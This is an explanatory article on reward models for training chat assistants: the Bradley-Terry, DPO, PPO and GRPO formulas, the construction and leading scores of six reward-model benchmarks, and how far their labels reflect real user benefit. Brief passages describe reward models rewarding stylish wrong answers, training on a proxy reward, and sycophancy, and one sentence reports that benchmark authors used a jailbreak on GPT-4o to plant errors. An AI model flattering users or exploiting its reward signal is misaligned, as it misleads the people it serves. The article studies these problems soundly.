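# Reward-model benchmarks and what they measure of benefit to users

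## What is a reward model, and how does a benchmark score it?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number, the reward, meant to express how good the answer is. Developers of chat assistants use these numbers to train an assistant to give high-scoring answers, or to pick the highest-scoring answer out of several. The training method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) because the reward model usually learns from people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers rely on these judgements because nobody can write a formula for a good answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts a question about who is president, which has a right answer, with a request for a poem about an optimistic goldfish, where a reader can only say which poem is better.

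A benchmark for reward models tests their scores directly, using prompts with answers that somebody has already ranked. The result is the share of prompts on which the reward model's scores reproduce that ranking. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first such benchmark, and several others followed. Whether a high result means that the assistant's users end up better off depends heavily on the criterion used to rank the answers.

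### Training on pairs of answers

Reward models are trained on comparisons, in which a labeller reads a prompt and two answers and marks one answer as better. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Other projects ask labellers how strong their preference is, but most developers discard the strength and keep only a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer. The labeller can also be a language model. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on a mixture of 270,000 pairs in which OpenAI's GPT-4o had chosen the better answer.

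To build the reward model, developers usually start from an existing language model and attach a small output layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the answer into a single number. What remains is to connect that number to the comparisons, and the usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns every answer a strength and treats each observed preference as a noisy reflection of the two strengths. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

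P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Suppose A scores 2.1 and B scores 0.9. The gap is 1.2, and 1/(1 + exp(−1.2)) is about 0.77, so the model implies that a labeller would prefer A about 77% of the time. Scores of 102.1 and 100.9 would imply the same thing, because only the gap enters the formula. Both answers in a training pair also belong to the same prompt, so nothing in the formula ties the scale for one prompt to the scale for another. We can therefore conclude from these scores that the model rates A above B, but not that A is good.

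Training adjusts the model's weights to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. For one pair the loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If the labeller chose A in the example, the loss is −log 0.77, or about 0.26. If the labeller chose B, it is −log 0.23, or about 1.46. The strength of the push on the score gap equals one minus the probability the model gave the labelled winner, so here a wrongly ranked pair pushes more than three times as hard as a correctly ranked one (0.77 against 0.23). Over many thousands of pairs, the model learns to rank answers roughly as the labellers did. Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry form a useful approximation of human preferences, which seems suitably cautious because the form assumes that one number per answer is enough to represent them.

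### Scalar models, LLM judges and implicit rewards

The model just described is a scalar reward model, which takes one prompt and one answer and returns one number. Benchmarks also test two other kinds of system that can do the same job.

An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to compare or grade answers. The prompt might list criteria such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, include a warning against favouring the longer answer or the one shown first, and specify a format for the verdict. A developer can change which answers a judge rates highly by rewriting the prompt, without collecting new comparisons. In Malik and colleagues' results, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters, Skywork-Reward-V2, came first with an average of 84.1 out of 100. Two judges from the company Contextual AI came next with 82.1 and 80.5, and Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro reached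 79.5. These results make Lambert's claim that judges tend to trail dedicated reward models on reward-model benchmarks look too strong. The scalar model is much smaller than the second-placed judge, which has 72 billion parameters, and that matters to anyone who must score millions of answers during training.

The third kind is less obvious. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains an assistant on chosen and rejected answers without building a separate reward model at all. It uses the Bradley-Terry loss, but in place of a score it puts a quantity computed from the assistant's own probabilities:

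r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Here π(y|x) is the probability the trained model gives answer y for prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the model from which training started, and β is a constant that sets how strongly training keeps the new model close to the old one. The term Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt. The remaining term is an implicit reward, which is high if training has made an answer more likely than it was before. If DPO has tripled the probability of answer A and halved that of answer B, A gets the higher reward, even if B is still more likely.

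This lets a benchmark treat any DPO-trained assistant as a reward model if its starting model is available. But the two kinds of reward model perform differently. Lambert and colleagues found that the DPO-trained Tülu 2 70B ranked 97.5% of the ordinary chat pairs correctly but averaged only 52.8% on older preference test sets, barely above guessing. The reward models at the top of the same table scored 71% to 75% on those older sets.

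### Choosing an answer and training a policy

Best-of-N sampling is the simpler use of a reward model. A language model, called the policy, generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The policy's weights don't change. In rejection sampling, a closely related method, developers generate perhaps 10 to 30 answers per prompt and fine-tune the policy on the highest-scoring ones.

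RLHF changes the policy itself, in a loop. The policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm shifts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less so. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the goal as maximising

average reward − λ × KL(policy ‖ starting policy).

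The KL term measures how far the policy's output probabilities have drifted from those of the starting model, and λ sets how heavily this drift is penalized. The penalty is there because the reward is a stand-in for what the developers want. Razin and colleagues distinguish the proxy reward, which the reward model outputs, from the ground-truth reward, the unknown quantity that the developers want to increase. Training can directly increase only the proxy reward, in the hope that the ground-truth reward rises too.

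Algorithms differ mainly in how they determine whether a score is good for a given prompt. The raw score has no fixed zero, so it has to be compared with a baseline. The score minus the baseline is called the advantage. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind much of the early work on RLHF, gets its baseline from an extra model, the value function, which predicts at each token (a word or piece of a word) how much reward is still to come. It also limits each update. Let ρ be the probability of a token under the policy now, divided by its probability under the policy that generated the answer, and let A be the advantage. PPO maximises

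min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where the clip function holds ρ within the stated range. With ε at 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops gaining once it has become 1.2 times as likely as it was. Further gains have to wait for fresh answers and fresh scores.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced, does not use the value function. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. For the four scores above, the mean is 2.0 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 1.41 and 0. The update makes the third answer more likely and the first less likely, and the other two answers contribute nothing to it.

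Best-of-N depends only on which answer scores highest. PPO and GRPO also depend on how far apart the scores are, which is one reason a reward model can work well for best-of-N but poorly for PPO or GRPO, or the reverse.

### Ranking accuracy, by hand

Benchmarks mostly report ranking accuracy, which is the share of items on which the reward model gives its highest score to the answer the benchmark labels as better. In RewardBench, each item is a prompt with one chosen and one rejected answer, and the reward model is correct if it scores the chosen answer higher. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. In most of RewardBench 2, each item has one good answer and three bad ones, and the good answer must score higher than all three. Guessing would then be correct only 25% of the time, which leaves a wider gap between the accuracy of a useless reward model and a strong one.

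A toy benchmark with four items of the second kind shows the arithmetic. The scores are invented.

| Item | Score of the labelled-better answer | Scores of the other three | Best of four? | Pairs won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.9, 0.4, −0.3 | yes | 3 of 3 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.6, 0.2, −0.5 | no | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.1, 0.0, −1.2 | yes | 3 of 3 |
| 4 | −0.6 | 0.8, −0.9, −1.1 | no | 2 of 3 |

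Under the one-in-four rule, the reward model gets two of the four items right, or 50%. When the same items are split into twelve pairs, it gets ten right, or 83%. Accuracies from benchmarks with different formats therefore can't be compared without accounting for the chance level of each. The reward model gets item 4 wrong because another answer scored higher, not because of the negative score itself.

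The count also ignores the size of each win. Item 1 is a win by 1.2 and item 3 a win by 0.2. Under Bradley-Terry, these margins correspond to 77% and 55% probabilities that the higher-scoring response is preferred, yet each counts as one win. Razin and colleagues show that the missing information matters for training, because a policy can improve very slowly if the reward model ranks its answers correctly but gives them nearly equal scores.

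Accuracy measures agreement with labels, and labellers disagree with each other. Lambert and colleagues note that this disagreement caps accuracy at somewhere between 60% and 70% on test sets from earlier RLHF projects. To address this, they built many of their pairs around a checkable flaw, such as a bug in a program or a wrong fact. This makes the labels more reliable, but they then cover fewer of the ways one response can be better than another.

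### Eight ways an answer can be better for its user

The list below separates eight things "better" can mean to the person who asked. It is a working list for comparing benchmarks and is not taken from any of them. Its entries overlap; for example, a wrong fact can spoil a later outcome. Other ways of dividing the list could also be reasonable.

| Dimension | What makes an answer better | When somebody can tell |
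|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Its facts, reasoning or code are right | At once, given a reference answer or a test |
| Following instructions | It does what the prompt asked, within the limits the prompt set | At once |
| Avoiding acute harm | It gives no dangerous advice and no help with dangerous acts | Mostly at once |
| Immediate satisfaction | The user likes it on reading it | At once, by asking the user |
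| Fit to the particular user | It suits this person's knowledge, circumstances and aims | On reading, but only with knowledge of the user |
| Endorsement in hindsight | The user, looking back, is glad of it | Days or weeks later |
| Independent judgement | It leaves the user better able to think and decide unaided | After later tasks, some of them without the assistant |
| Later outcomes | The user's work, health, money, relationships or beliefs turn out better | Weeks to years later |

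A request from Lambert's book shows how the dimensions can diverge: "Help, I have to give a presentation tomorrow and I'm panicking." Lambert illustrates style with one blunt reply and one warm one. Suppose instead that the user has pasted in the slides, and the two replies differ in how much of the work they leave to the user. The first is a complete script to read aloud. The second asks the user to pick the three points the audience should remember and lays out a half-hour rehearsal.

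Both answers can be accurate, neither is dangerous, and "help" is too vague an instruction to decide between them. The script probably gives more immediate satisfaction, since it stops the panic. The rehearsal probably does more for independent judgement, because the user will know the material when the audience asks questions and will have a method for the next talk. Which answer fits better depends on the user. Someone who has to read out a safety notice once needs the script, while a new manager who presents every month may be better served by the rehearsal. Either answer could turn out better in hindsight or lead to better later outcomes. The script might get the user through tomorrow's talk, and a rehearsal at midnight might go badly.

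A scalar reward model must still score one of the two answers higher, and the labels determine which. If 100 labellers read both answers and 77 prefer the script, the Bradley-Terry loss for that pair is lowest when the script's score is about 1.2 higher than the other answer's, regardless of how the presentation goes.

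## What do the main reward-model benchmarks test?

For much of 2024, RewardBench was the only public benchmark for reward models. In October, four research groups published others, each meant to address something the group thought existing tests had missed. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) designed *RM-Bench* because they suspected that reward models could score well just by recognising the style of strong language models. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) was designed to use questions too hard for crowd workers to grade reliably, and *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) to cover a wider range of everyday requests. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), designed to use labels from ordinary users and automatic checks, with no language model as grader. Malik and colleagues released RewardBench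 2 in June 2025.

The six benchmarks differ in how the worse answers came about and in who or what decided that they were worse.

| Benchmark | Size | Source of prompts | Source of the worse answers | Who or what decided the label | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 pairs | Existing test sets | Weaker models, off-topic answers, bugs, unsafe replies | The existing test sets, plus human checks | Better answer outscores one other |
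| RM-Bench | 1,327 prompts, nine comparisons each | Existing test sets | Mostly GPT-4o, with natural or induced errors | Human annotators, unit tests, reference answers | Same, at three levels of style bias |
| JudgeBench | 350 pairs, plus 270 with answers by Claude models | Hard exam, puzzle, maths and coding sets | The same model's failed attempts | Reference answers and tests | Judge picks the better answer in both orders |
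| RMB | Over 18,000 pairs, about 3,200 prompts | Real conversations with ChatGPT | Lower-graded answers from 14 models | GPT-4 Turbo | Better answer outscores one other, or a whole list |
| PPE, human votes | 16,038 pairs | Users of Chatbot Arena | Answers from 20 strong models | The user who wrote the prompt | Reward model agrees with the vote |
| PPE, correctness | 2,555 prompts, 32 answers each | Existing test sets | The same model's failed attempts | Automatic checks | Correct answer outscores a wrong one, or comes top of up to 32 |
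| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts | Mostly unreleased user requests | Natural errors, induced errors, off-topic answers | Varies by domain | Better answer outscores three others, except in Ties |

### Pairs with a known flaw

Lambert and colleagues assembled most of RewardBench from other researchers' published test sets and sorted the pairs of answers into four categories. The 358 pairs in Chat come from AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, two collections of open-ended requests. In many of these pairs, one answer is much better than the other. In one group of 100, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the better answer and Alpaca 7B, a small early chat model, wrote the worse one. Another group pairs MT-Bench answers rated 10 with answers rated 1.

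Chat Hard has 456 pairs of answers with less obvious differences. Of these, 37 come from MT-Bench and have close ratings. The other 419 come from LLMBar, a set designed to mislead LLM judges. In over half of the LLMBar pairs, the rejected answer reads well but responds to a slightly different prompt.

Safety has 740 pairs. In 490 of them, the prompt calls for a refusal and the rejected answer complies. The other 250 prompts contain alarming words but are harmless, so the helpful reply is the better one. Without those 250, a reward model could score perfectly by always preferring the refusal.

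Reasoning is the largest category, with 1,431 pairs. Of these, 447 are maths problems, each with a reference solution and a model's wrong solution. The other 984 are programming tasks, 164 in each of six languages, each with working code and a buggy version. Lambert and colleagues give the maths pairs extra weight so that maths and code count equally. They also included about 17,200 pairs from older preference test sets in the original overall score, but at half the weight of the other categories because the labels were noisy and the tasks poorly defined.

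The top reward model in the RewardBench paper, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, scored 89.0 overall, with 96.9 on Chat, 76.8 on Chat Hard, 92.2 on Safety and 97.3 on Reasoning. Another model, FsfairX-LLaMA3, scored 99.4 on Chat, getting only two of the 358 pairs wrong. Chat was therefore of little use for telling good reward models apart, even when the benchmark was new.

### Right and wrong answers in the same style

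If a strong model writes the better answers and a weak model writes the worse ones, a reward model can succeed by recognising which model wrote each answer. Liu and colleagues illustrate a weakness this can hide with three answers about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box is both alive and dead until someone looks. The correct answer describes the cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, and one reward model, URM-LLaMa-3-8B, scores it 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" makes the answer wrong but lowers the score only to 4.47. Adding a closing clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raises its score to 4.66. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these scores give the longer wrong answer a 54% chance of being preferred to the correct one.

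Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o to write both answers in most pairs, to separate substance from style. For chat, they took factual questions from AlpacaEval and used a jailbreak, a prompt that overrides a model's usual restraint, to get factual errors into the worse answers. Human annotators then checked both answers. The chat category is small, with 129 prompts according to the paper's statistics and 183 according to its text. For 228 coding tasks and 529 maths problems, they sampled GPT-4o repeatedly and kept one correct and one incorrect answer, as judged by unit tests or reference solutions. The 441 safety prompts include 284 harmful ones and 157 that only sound harmful, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. An uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful replies, so style may still reveal which model wrote an answer in that category.

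Each answer then comes in three styles: a short summary, a detailed answer in plain text, and a detailed answer with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. Pairing each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. Liu and colleagues call a comparison easy if the right answer has the richer style, normal if the styles match, and hard if the wrong answer has the richer style. A reward model that judged only style, and always preferred the richer one, would score 100% on the easy comparisons, 0% on the hard ones and, by chance, 50% on the normal ones, for an average of 50%.

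Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the strongest reward models tested, averaged 70.1%. On the hard comparisons, state-of-the-art reward models reached only 46.6%, which is worse than guessing. Some of the remaining difficulty may come from length. In the chat category, the detailed wrong answers average 406 tokens and the detailed right answers 351, so a reward model that scores longer answers higher loses points there even when the styles nominally match.

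Tan and colleagues also drew both answers from one model, for a different reason. They argue that a model that gets a question right only some of the time will also have trouble telling its right answers from its wrong ones. They sampled GPT-4o several times on each question and kept only questions with at least one right and one wrong answer. This produced 154 pairs on academic knowledge, 98 on reasoning puzzles, 56 on competition maths and 42 on coding. GPT-4o-mini then rechecked the solutions, and the researchers dropped any where it disagreed with the automatic checker, because the checker had often marked correct answers wrong over formatting.

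Pairs made this way are likely to be hardest for GPT-4o itself. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026) uses the original 350 pairs and another 270 with answers by Claude models, which make it possible to check results against answers from a different model.

JudgeBench is mainly a test for LLM judges. A judge sees each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped, and contradictory verdicts count as an error. A judge that guessed at random each time would be right on only 25% of pairs. Order can't affect a scalar reward model, so its chance level is 50%. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review that covers JudgeBench, reports that reward models score 59% to 64%, a little above chance.

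The correctness half of PPE applies the same idea on a larger scale. Frick and colleagues took questions from five test sets: MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge), MATH, GPQA (difficult science), MBPP-Plus (programming) and IFEval (following instructions). Four language models answered up to 500 questions from each set, 32 times per question, and each test set's own checker marked the answers. The researchers generally dropped questions with fewer than 10% or more than 90% correct answers, partly because a model's rare correct answers to a multiple-choice question may come from luck and nonsensical reasoning.

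The best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, averaged 69% on pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Claude 3.5, used as a judge, averaged 68% with one prompt and 59% with another. The better prompt came from the Arena-Hard benchmark and, according to Tan and colleagues, has the judge write its own answer before comparing the pair. Changing only the prompt made a nine-point difference, larger than most of the gaps between reward models in the same table. No model scored above 63% on GPQA.

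Frick and colleagues also used each reward model to pick from increasingly large sets of answers, up to all 32. A larger set is more likely to include a correct answer, but also more likely to include a wrong one that the reward model scores too highly. On the programming questions, many reward models' picks got worse as the set grew past a certain size, a decline that a single pairwise accuracy figure can't show.

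### Users' votes and a model's grades

The labels for the other half of PPE come from Chatbot Arena, a website where a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. Frick and colleagues sampled 50,000 of these comparisons, removed duplicates, personal information and potentially harmful conversations, and drew 16,038 from the rest. The votes come from 6,120 people. The prompts cover more than 121 languages, though 8,842 prompts are in English. Voters had no rubric, so each label reflects whatever mattered to that voter.

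Besides accuracy on individual votes, Frick and colleagues measure whether the reward model ranks the 20 language models in the same order as the voters do. Random mistakes mostly cancel out in the ranking, but if the reward model consistently favours one model's style, the ranking will be wrong even when accuracy on single votes looks reasonable.

Zhou and colleagues used a language model to grade answers instead. They took most prompts from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and sorted them into 37 scenarios for helpfulness, such as translation, and 12 for harmlessness, such as privacy and nonviolent crime. Fourteen language models, from the top to the bottom of public leaderboards, wrote the answers. GPT-4 Turbo read each prompt, listed five features that a good answer should have, and scored each answer out of five on how well it matched them. The researchers paired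 answers with different scores, but left out pairs with a gap of 2.5 or more as too easy.

To check the grades, three annotators compared the answers in a random sample of 200 pairs. They agreed with GPT-4 on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs. They agreed with RewardBench about as often on helpfulness (74.8%) but more often on harmlessness (89.1%), where most of its pairs contrast a refusal with a harmful reply. RMB also includes pairs of harmless answers in which one handles the request better. For instance, a flat refusal may be right for a request about violent crime but cold in reply to someone who mentions self-harm. The drawback of this finer distinction is that people disagree with nearly a quarter of the labels, so a reward model that matched the annotators perfectly would lose points on all of those pairs.

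RMB also has a harder version, where the reward model must rank the best answer above every other answer on a list. Each list has at least two losing answers, so a random ranking succeeds at most a third of the time. GPT-4o, used as a judge, scored 81.5% on helpfulness pairs but 63.9% on helpfulness lists. It still had the highest overall average, at 73.8%, while the best scalar model, Starling-RM-34B, averaged 71.2%.

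GPT-4 Turbo produced the labels, so GPT-4o may have benefited from having similar preferences. The advantage can't have been overwhelming, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o on both helpfulness measures. Claude did much worse on harmlessness, apparently in part because safety training sometimes leads judges to return a neutral verdict on harmful material. Among the top ten models, the rankings on helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of −0.57, so an overall average can hide a large weakness in one of them.

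### The six domains of RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues wanted RewardBench 2 to use prompts that no reward model could have been trained on. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unreleased requests that users agreed to share through WildChat. The researchers compared the full set with twenty widely used tests of language models and found no overlap. Twenty language models wrote most of the answers, and people wrote some. Using many models matters because reward models slightly favour text by the language model they were built from, as Malik and colleagues found in a separate experiment.

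Factuality, with 475 prompts, tests whether a reward model can spot a wrong fact in an otherwise good answer. Some wrong answers are natural mistakes, and others come from models told to include subtle errors, such as an invented "bat-smacking bonus" in an account of cricket. GPT-4o sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then chose the most accurate answer in each group of four, and the researchers discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. They spot-checked the results but did not verify every item, so the labels could still contain misconceptions that both models share. Natural mistakes were harder for reward models to detect than induced ones, which suggests that scores on benchmarks with planted errors somewhat overstate how well reward models would detect real ones.

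Precise Instruction Following has 160 prompts. Malik and colleagues added a checkable constraint to each user request, such as answering without the letter "u" or ending every sentence with an emoji. Each prompt has four answers, and a short program checks which one complies. An answer may obey the constraint and still be poor, and it's unclear whether such an answer is better than a good one that breaks the constraint. The other domains mostly avoid this problem. To limit it, the researchers took all four answers from the same model and dropped constraints that badly damaged the writing, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet.

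For the 183 Math prompts, several models answered each question five times, and the most common result became the provisional correct answer. A small Llama model compared the answers with that result. Because both steps produce errors, the researchers checked every item by hand.

Safety has 450 items based on CoCoNot, an existing classification of requests that a model should decline fully or in part. GPT-4o graded the answers against a rubric for each type of request, and people checked all the items. Malik and colleagues left out categories on which reasonable users disagree, including subjective questions and requests that treat the model as a person. Each item has one answer that declines and three that comply. In one example, a user asks for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, and the correct answer is to refuse. Since the better answer always declines to some extent, a reward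 model that favours refusals too strongly would lose points on RewardBench's 250 harmless prompts but not here.

Focus, the largest domain with 495 prompts, tests whether an answer addresses the request. A language model rewrote each prompt slightly, and answers to the rewritten versions serve as the three wrong answers to the original. For a prompt about the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, for example, the wrong answers discuss the bombings' environmental effects, changes in American public opinion and post-war diplomacy. Answers are labeled right or wrong according to which version of the prompt they were written for. The researchers verified this method but not each item.

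The last domain, Ties, has 102 prompts with several equally good answers, which the researchers wrote by hand with some help from AI models. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers. The score combines two tests. The reward model must score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between the lowest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer should be larger than the spread of scores among the correct answers.

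Suppose a reward model gives red 2.0, green 1.6 and brown 0.9. It passes both tests, because the gap between green and brown (0.7) is larger than the spread between red and green (0.4). If it gives red 3.0, green 1.2 and brown 0.9, the order is still right, but the gap is 0.3 and the spread is 1.8. Training on those scores would push the assistant towards always saying "red" more strongly than away from saying "brown". No other domain in the benchmark measures the size of these gaps.

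### Leading scores by domain

The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so a Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as a Focus prompt. The scores below come from Malik and colleagues' table, not from the models' developers. Malik and colleagues trained the reward model in the last row.

| Model | Factuality | Focus | Math | Precise Instruction Following | Safety | Ties | Average |
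|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.6 | 98.4 | 77.6 | 66.3 | 96.7 | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b (judge) | 87.2 | 96.8 | 72.7 | 54.4 | 91.3 | 90.1 | 82.1 |
| LMUnit-llama3.1-70b (judge) | 84.6 | 97.0 | 71.6 | 48.8 | 90.7 | 90.6 | 80.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | 75.5 | 80.5 | 89.8 | 61.9 | 88.1 | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 (judge) | 82.7 | 86.2 | 74.9 | 41.9 | 89.5 | 83.7 | 76.5 |
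| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 81.3 | 86.5 | 69.9 | 41.9 | 88.4 | 88.3 | 76.1 |

The newest general-purpose models in the table are from mid-2025, so the table doesn't show how well 2026 language models would perform as judges.

No model leads in every domain. Gemini 2.5 Pro is 12 points ahead of the Skywork model on Math and 18 points behind it on Focus, so a developer who cared mainly about one of these domains would not choose by the overall ranking. Precise Instruction Following is the weakest domain for every model in the table. It has only 160 prompts, so its scores are less precise than they look. The gap between the Skywork model's 66.3 and Gemini's 61.9 is about seven prompts.

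The judges' scores depend partly on how they are tested. Malik and colleagues tried both showing a judge all four answers at once and having it rate each one separately from 1 to 10, and they reported the higher score. Separate ratings often produced ties, for which the judge received partial credit. On Safety, the providers' content filters may have blocked some requests.

### Saturation and contamination

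A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores don't show which is better. RewardBench's Chat category was saturated from the start, and by 2025 many reward models scored high on the whole benchmark. These models scored about 20 points lower on average on RewardBench 2.

Much of that drop could come from the change of format. If its mistakes were independent, a reward model that ranks the right answer above any one wrong answer 90% of the time would score 90% on pairs but only about 73% (0.9³) against three wrong answers. The mistakes probably aren't independent, because a right answer with an unusually low score will lose to several wrong answers at once, so the effect of the format should be smaller. Still, Zhou and colleagues found an average decline of 17.5% when they moved from pairs to lists within RMB. Although the 20-point drop is good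 evidence that RewardBench 2 is harder, it is therefore weak evidence that earlier scores were inflated.

RewardBench consists largely of public prompts, which can end up in training data and inflate scores, a problem known as contamination. Skywork's developers removed 4,957 pairs from a training set of about 80,000 because they overlapped with RewardBench. Training on such pairs may teach a reward model the correct verdicts for part of the test, so its score would overstate how well it judges new prompts.

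Malik and colleagues also raise the possibility of "metric capture". Developers who follow a leaderboard tend to choose the data and settings that raise their position on it, so scores can improve faster than the underlying ability, even if no test item leaks. As evidence, they report that scores on the two RewardBench versions agree less closely for other developers' reward models than for their own, which they did not tune to either benchmark. Metric capture could explain this difference, but so could the greater variety in size, design and training data among the other developers' models.

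Other results from Malik and colleagues point more directly to a problem with the training data. They trained two reward models from Tülu 3 8B SFT using only Skywork's preference data, and these scored 88.3 and 87.1 on RewardBench. A third, trained from the same starting model on both the Skywork data and the GPT-4o-labelled mixture, scored 85.9. On RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and both halves of PPE, the third model beats the other two. The differences are small, at roughly one to two and a half points, but the Skywork-only models lead only on RewardBench. Direct overlap may not be the cause, since Skywork's developers chose the data to produce high scores on existing benchmarks.

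In the same experiments, Malik and colleagues report that RewardBench 2 scores across 17 reward models have a correlation of 0.97 with RewardBench and 0.89 with PPE's human votes, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But three of the 17 are weak models trained on deliberately reversed labels. Two of them score far below the rest on every test, which raises both correlations. Recalculating from the published scores without those three gives about 0.90 for RewardBench and about 0.46 for the human votes.

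The 0.46 is a rough figure because it comes from only 14 reward models, whose accuracy on the votes ranges only from 59.5% to 63.5%, but the contrast is still large enough to matter. Benchmarks with labels based on checkable flaws seem to measure much the same ability, and predicting users' votes seems to require something else as well.

### Specialised suites

Other benchmarks are narrower, and several are altered versions of RewardBench. M-RewardBench tests reward models in many languages, and reWordBench changes the wording or adds typing errors to check whether the model still ranks the same answer higher. Malik and colleagues also list suites for mathematical reasoning, answers based on retrieved documents, web agents, images and individual steps of reasoning. Other suites cover long-form writing, legal work, counselling, individual users' preferences and deep research, in which a model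 searches many sources and writes a report. A high general score is limited evidence of performance in these areas, since even within RewardBench 2 the same model can be near the top in one domain and well behind in another.

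## Which parts of user benefit do the test categories cover?

The general benchmarks mostly test whether an answer is correct, follows the prompt and avoids acute harm. Only PPE uses the votes of the people who wrote the prompts. None of the benchmarks' labels depend on how the user fared later.

The table below shows how each test category covers the eight dimensions of user benefit from the first section. "Direct" means the label depends on the dimension itself. "Proxy" means a person or model judged the answer as a whole and could have taken the dimension into account. "Absent" means neither is true. The last column combines endorsement in hindsight, independent judgement and later outcomes because their entries are identical.

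| Category | Correctness | Following instructions | Avoiding acute harm | Immediate satisfaction | Fit to the user | Hindsight, independence, later outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench: Chat | proxy | proxy | absent | proxy | absent | absent |
| RewardBench: Chat Hard | absent | direct | absent | absent | absent | absent |
| RewardBench: Safety | absent | direct | direct | absent | absent | absent |
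| RewardBench: Reasoning | direct | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent |
| RM-Bench: Chat, Code, Math | direct | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent |
| RM-Bench: Safety | absent | direct | direct | absent | absent | absent |
| JudgeBench | direct | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent |
| RMB: helpfulness | proxy | proxy | absent | proxy | proxy | absent |
| RMB: harmlessness | absent | absent | proxy | proxy | proxy | absent |
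| PPE: human votes | proxy | proxy | absent | direct | proxy | absent |
| PPE: correctness | direct | direct | absent | absent | absent | absent |
| RewardBench 2: Factuality, Math, Ties | direct | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent |
| RewardBench 2: Precise Instruction Following, Focus | absent | direct | absent | absent | absent | absent |
| RewardBench 2: Safety | absent | absent | direct | absent | absent | absent |

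Each entry describes most of a category's items, and some entries are debatable. The Safety categories of RewardBench and RM-Bench count as direct tests of following instructions because about a third of their prompts are harmless, and for those prompts the better answer is the one that does what the user asked. RMB is marked "proxy" for fit because GPT-4 Turbo listed the features of a good answer separately for each prompt, so it could take into account what the prompt revealed about the user. PPE's voters know their own circumstances and may vote accordingly. But the reward model receives only the prompt and the answers, so it can't account for anything the voter left out of the prompt.

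Even a "direct" entry can cover little of what the user cares about. In one Precise Instruction Following item, a user asks for the root meaning of "politics", and Malik and colleagues added the request to end every sentence with an emoji. The losing answers give much the same etymology but leave some sentences without an emoji. The item tests whether a reward model can check an instruction, but the person who typed the original question seems to gain little from the winning answer over the losing ones.

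The last column is the most contestable. The table does not count every correctness item as a proxy for later outcomes, although one could, since wrong answers often cause problems later. A Math item shows the reason. The user asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The correct answer says the triangle is acute and scalene, while the three losing answers call it obtuse, two of them after claiming that 80° is more than 90°. If the user is a pupil with homework, the correct answer will help tonight. Whether the pupil can classify the next triangle alone depends on how well the answer explains the method, but the label depends only on the result. PPE's voters may also guess at later consequences when they vote, but the benchmark has no way to correct wrong guesses.

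### Chat Hard and sycophancy

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user who should be corrected or challenged. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Chat Hard as a set of adversarial prompts for which the better answer is "less sycophantic or explicitly refuses". If that description were right, Chat Hard would be the only category in the table aimed at sycophancy, and it should be rated at least a "proxy" for independent judgement.

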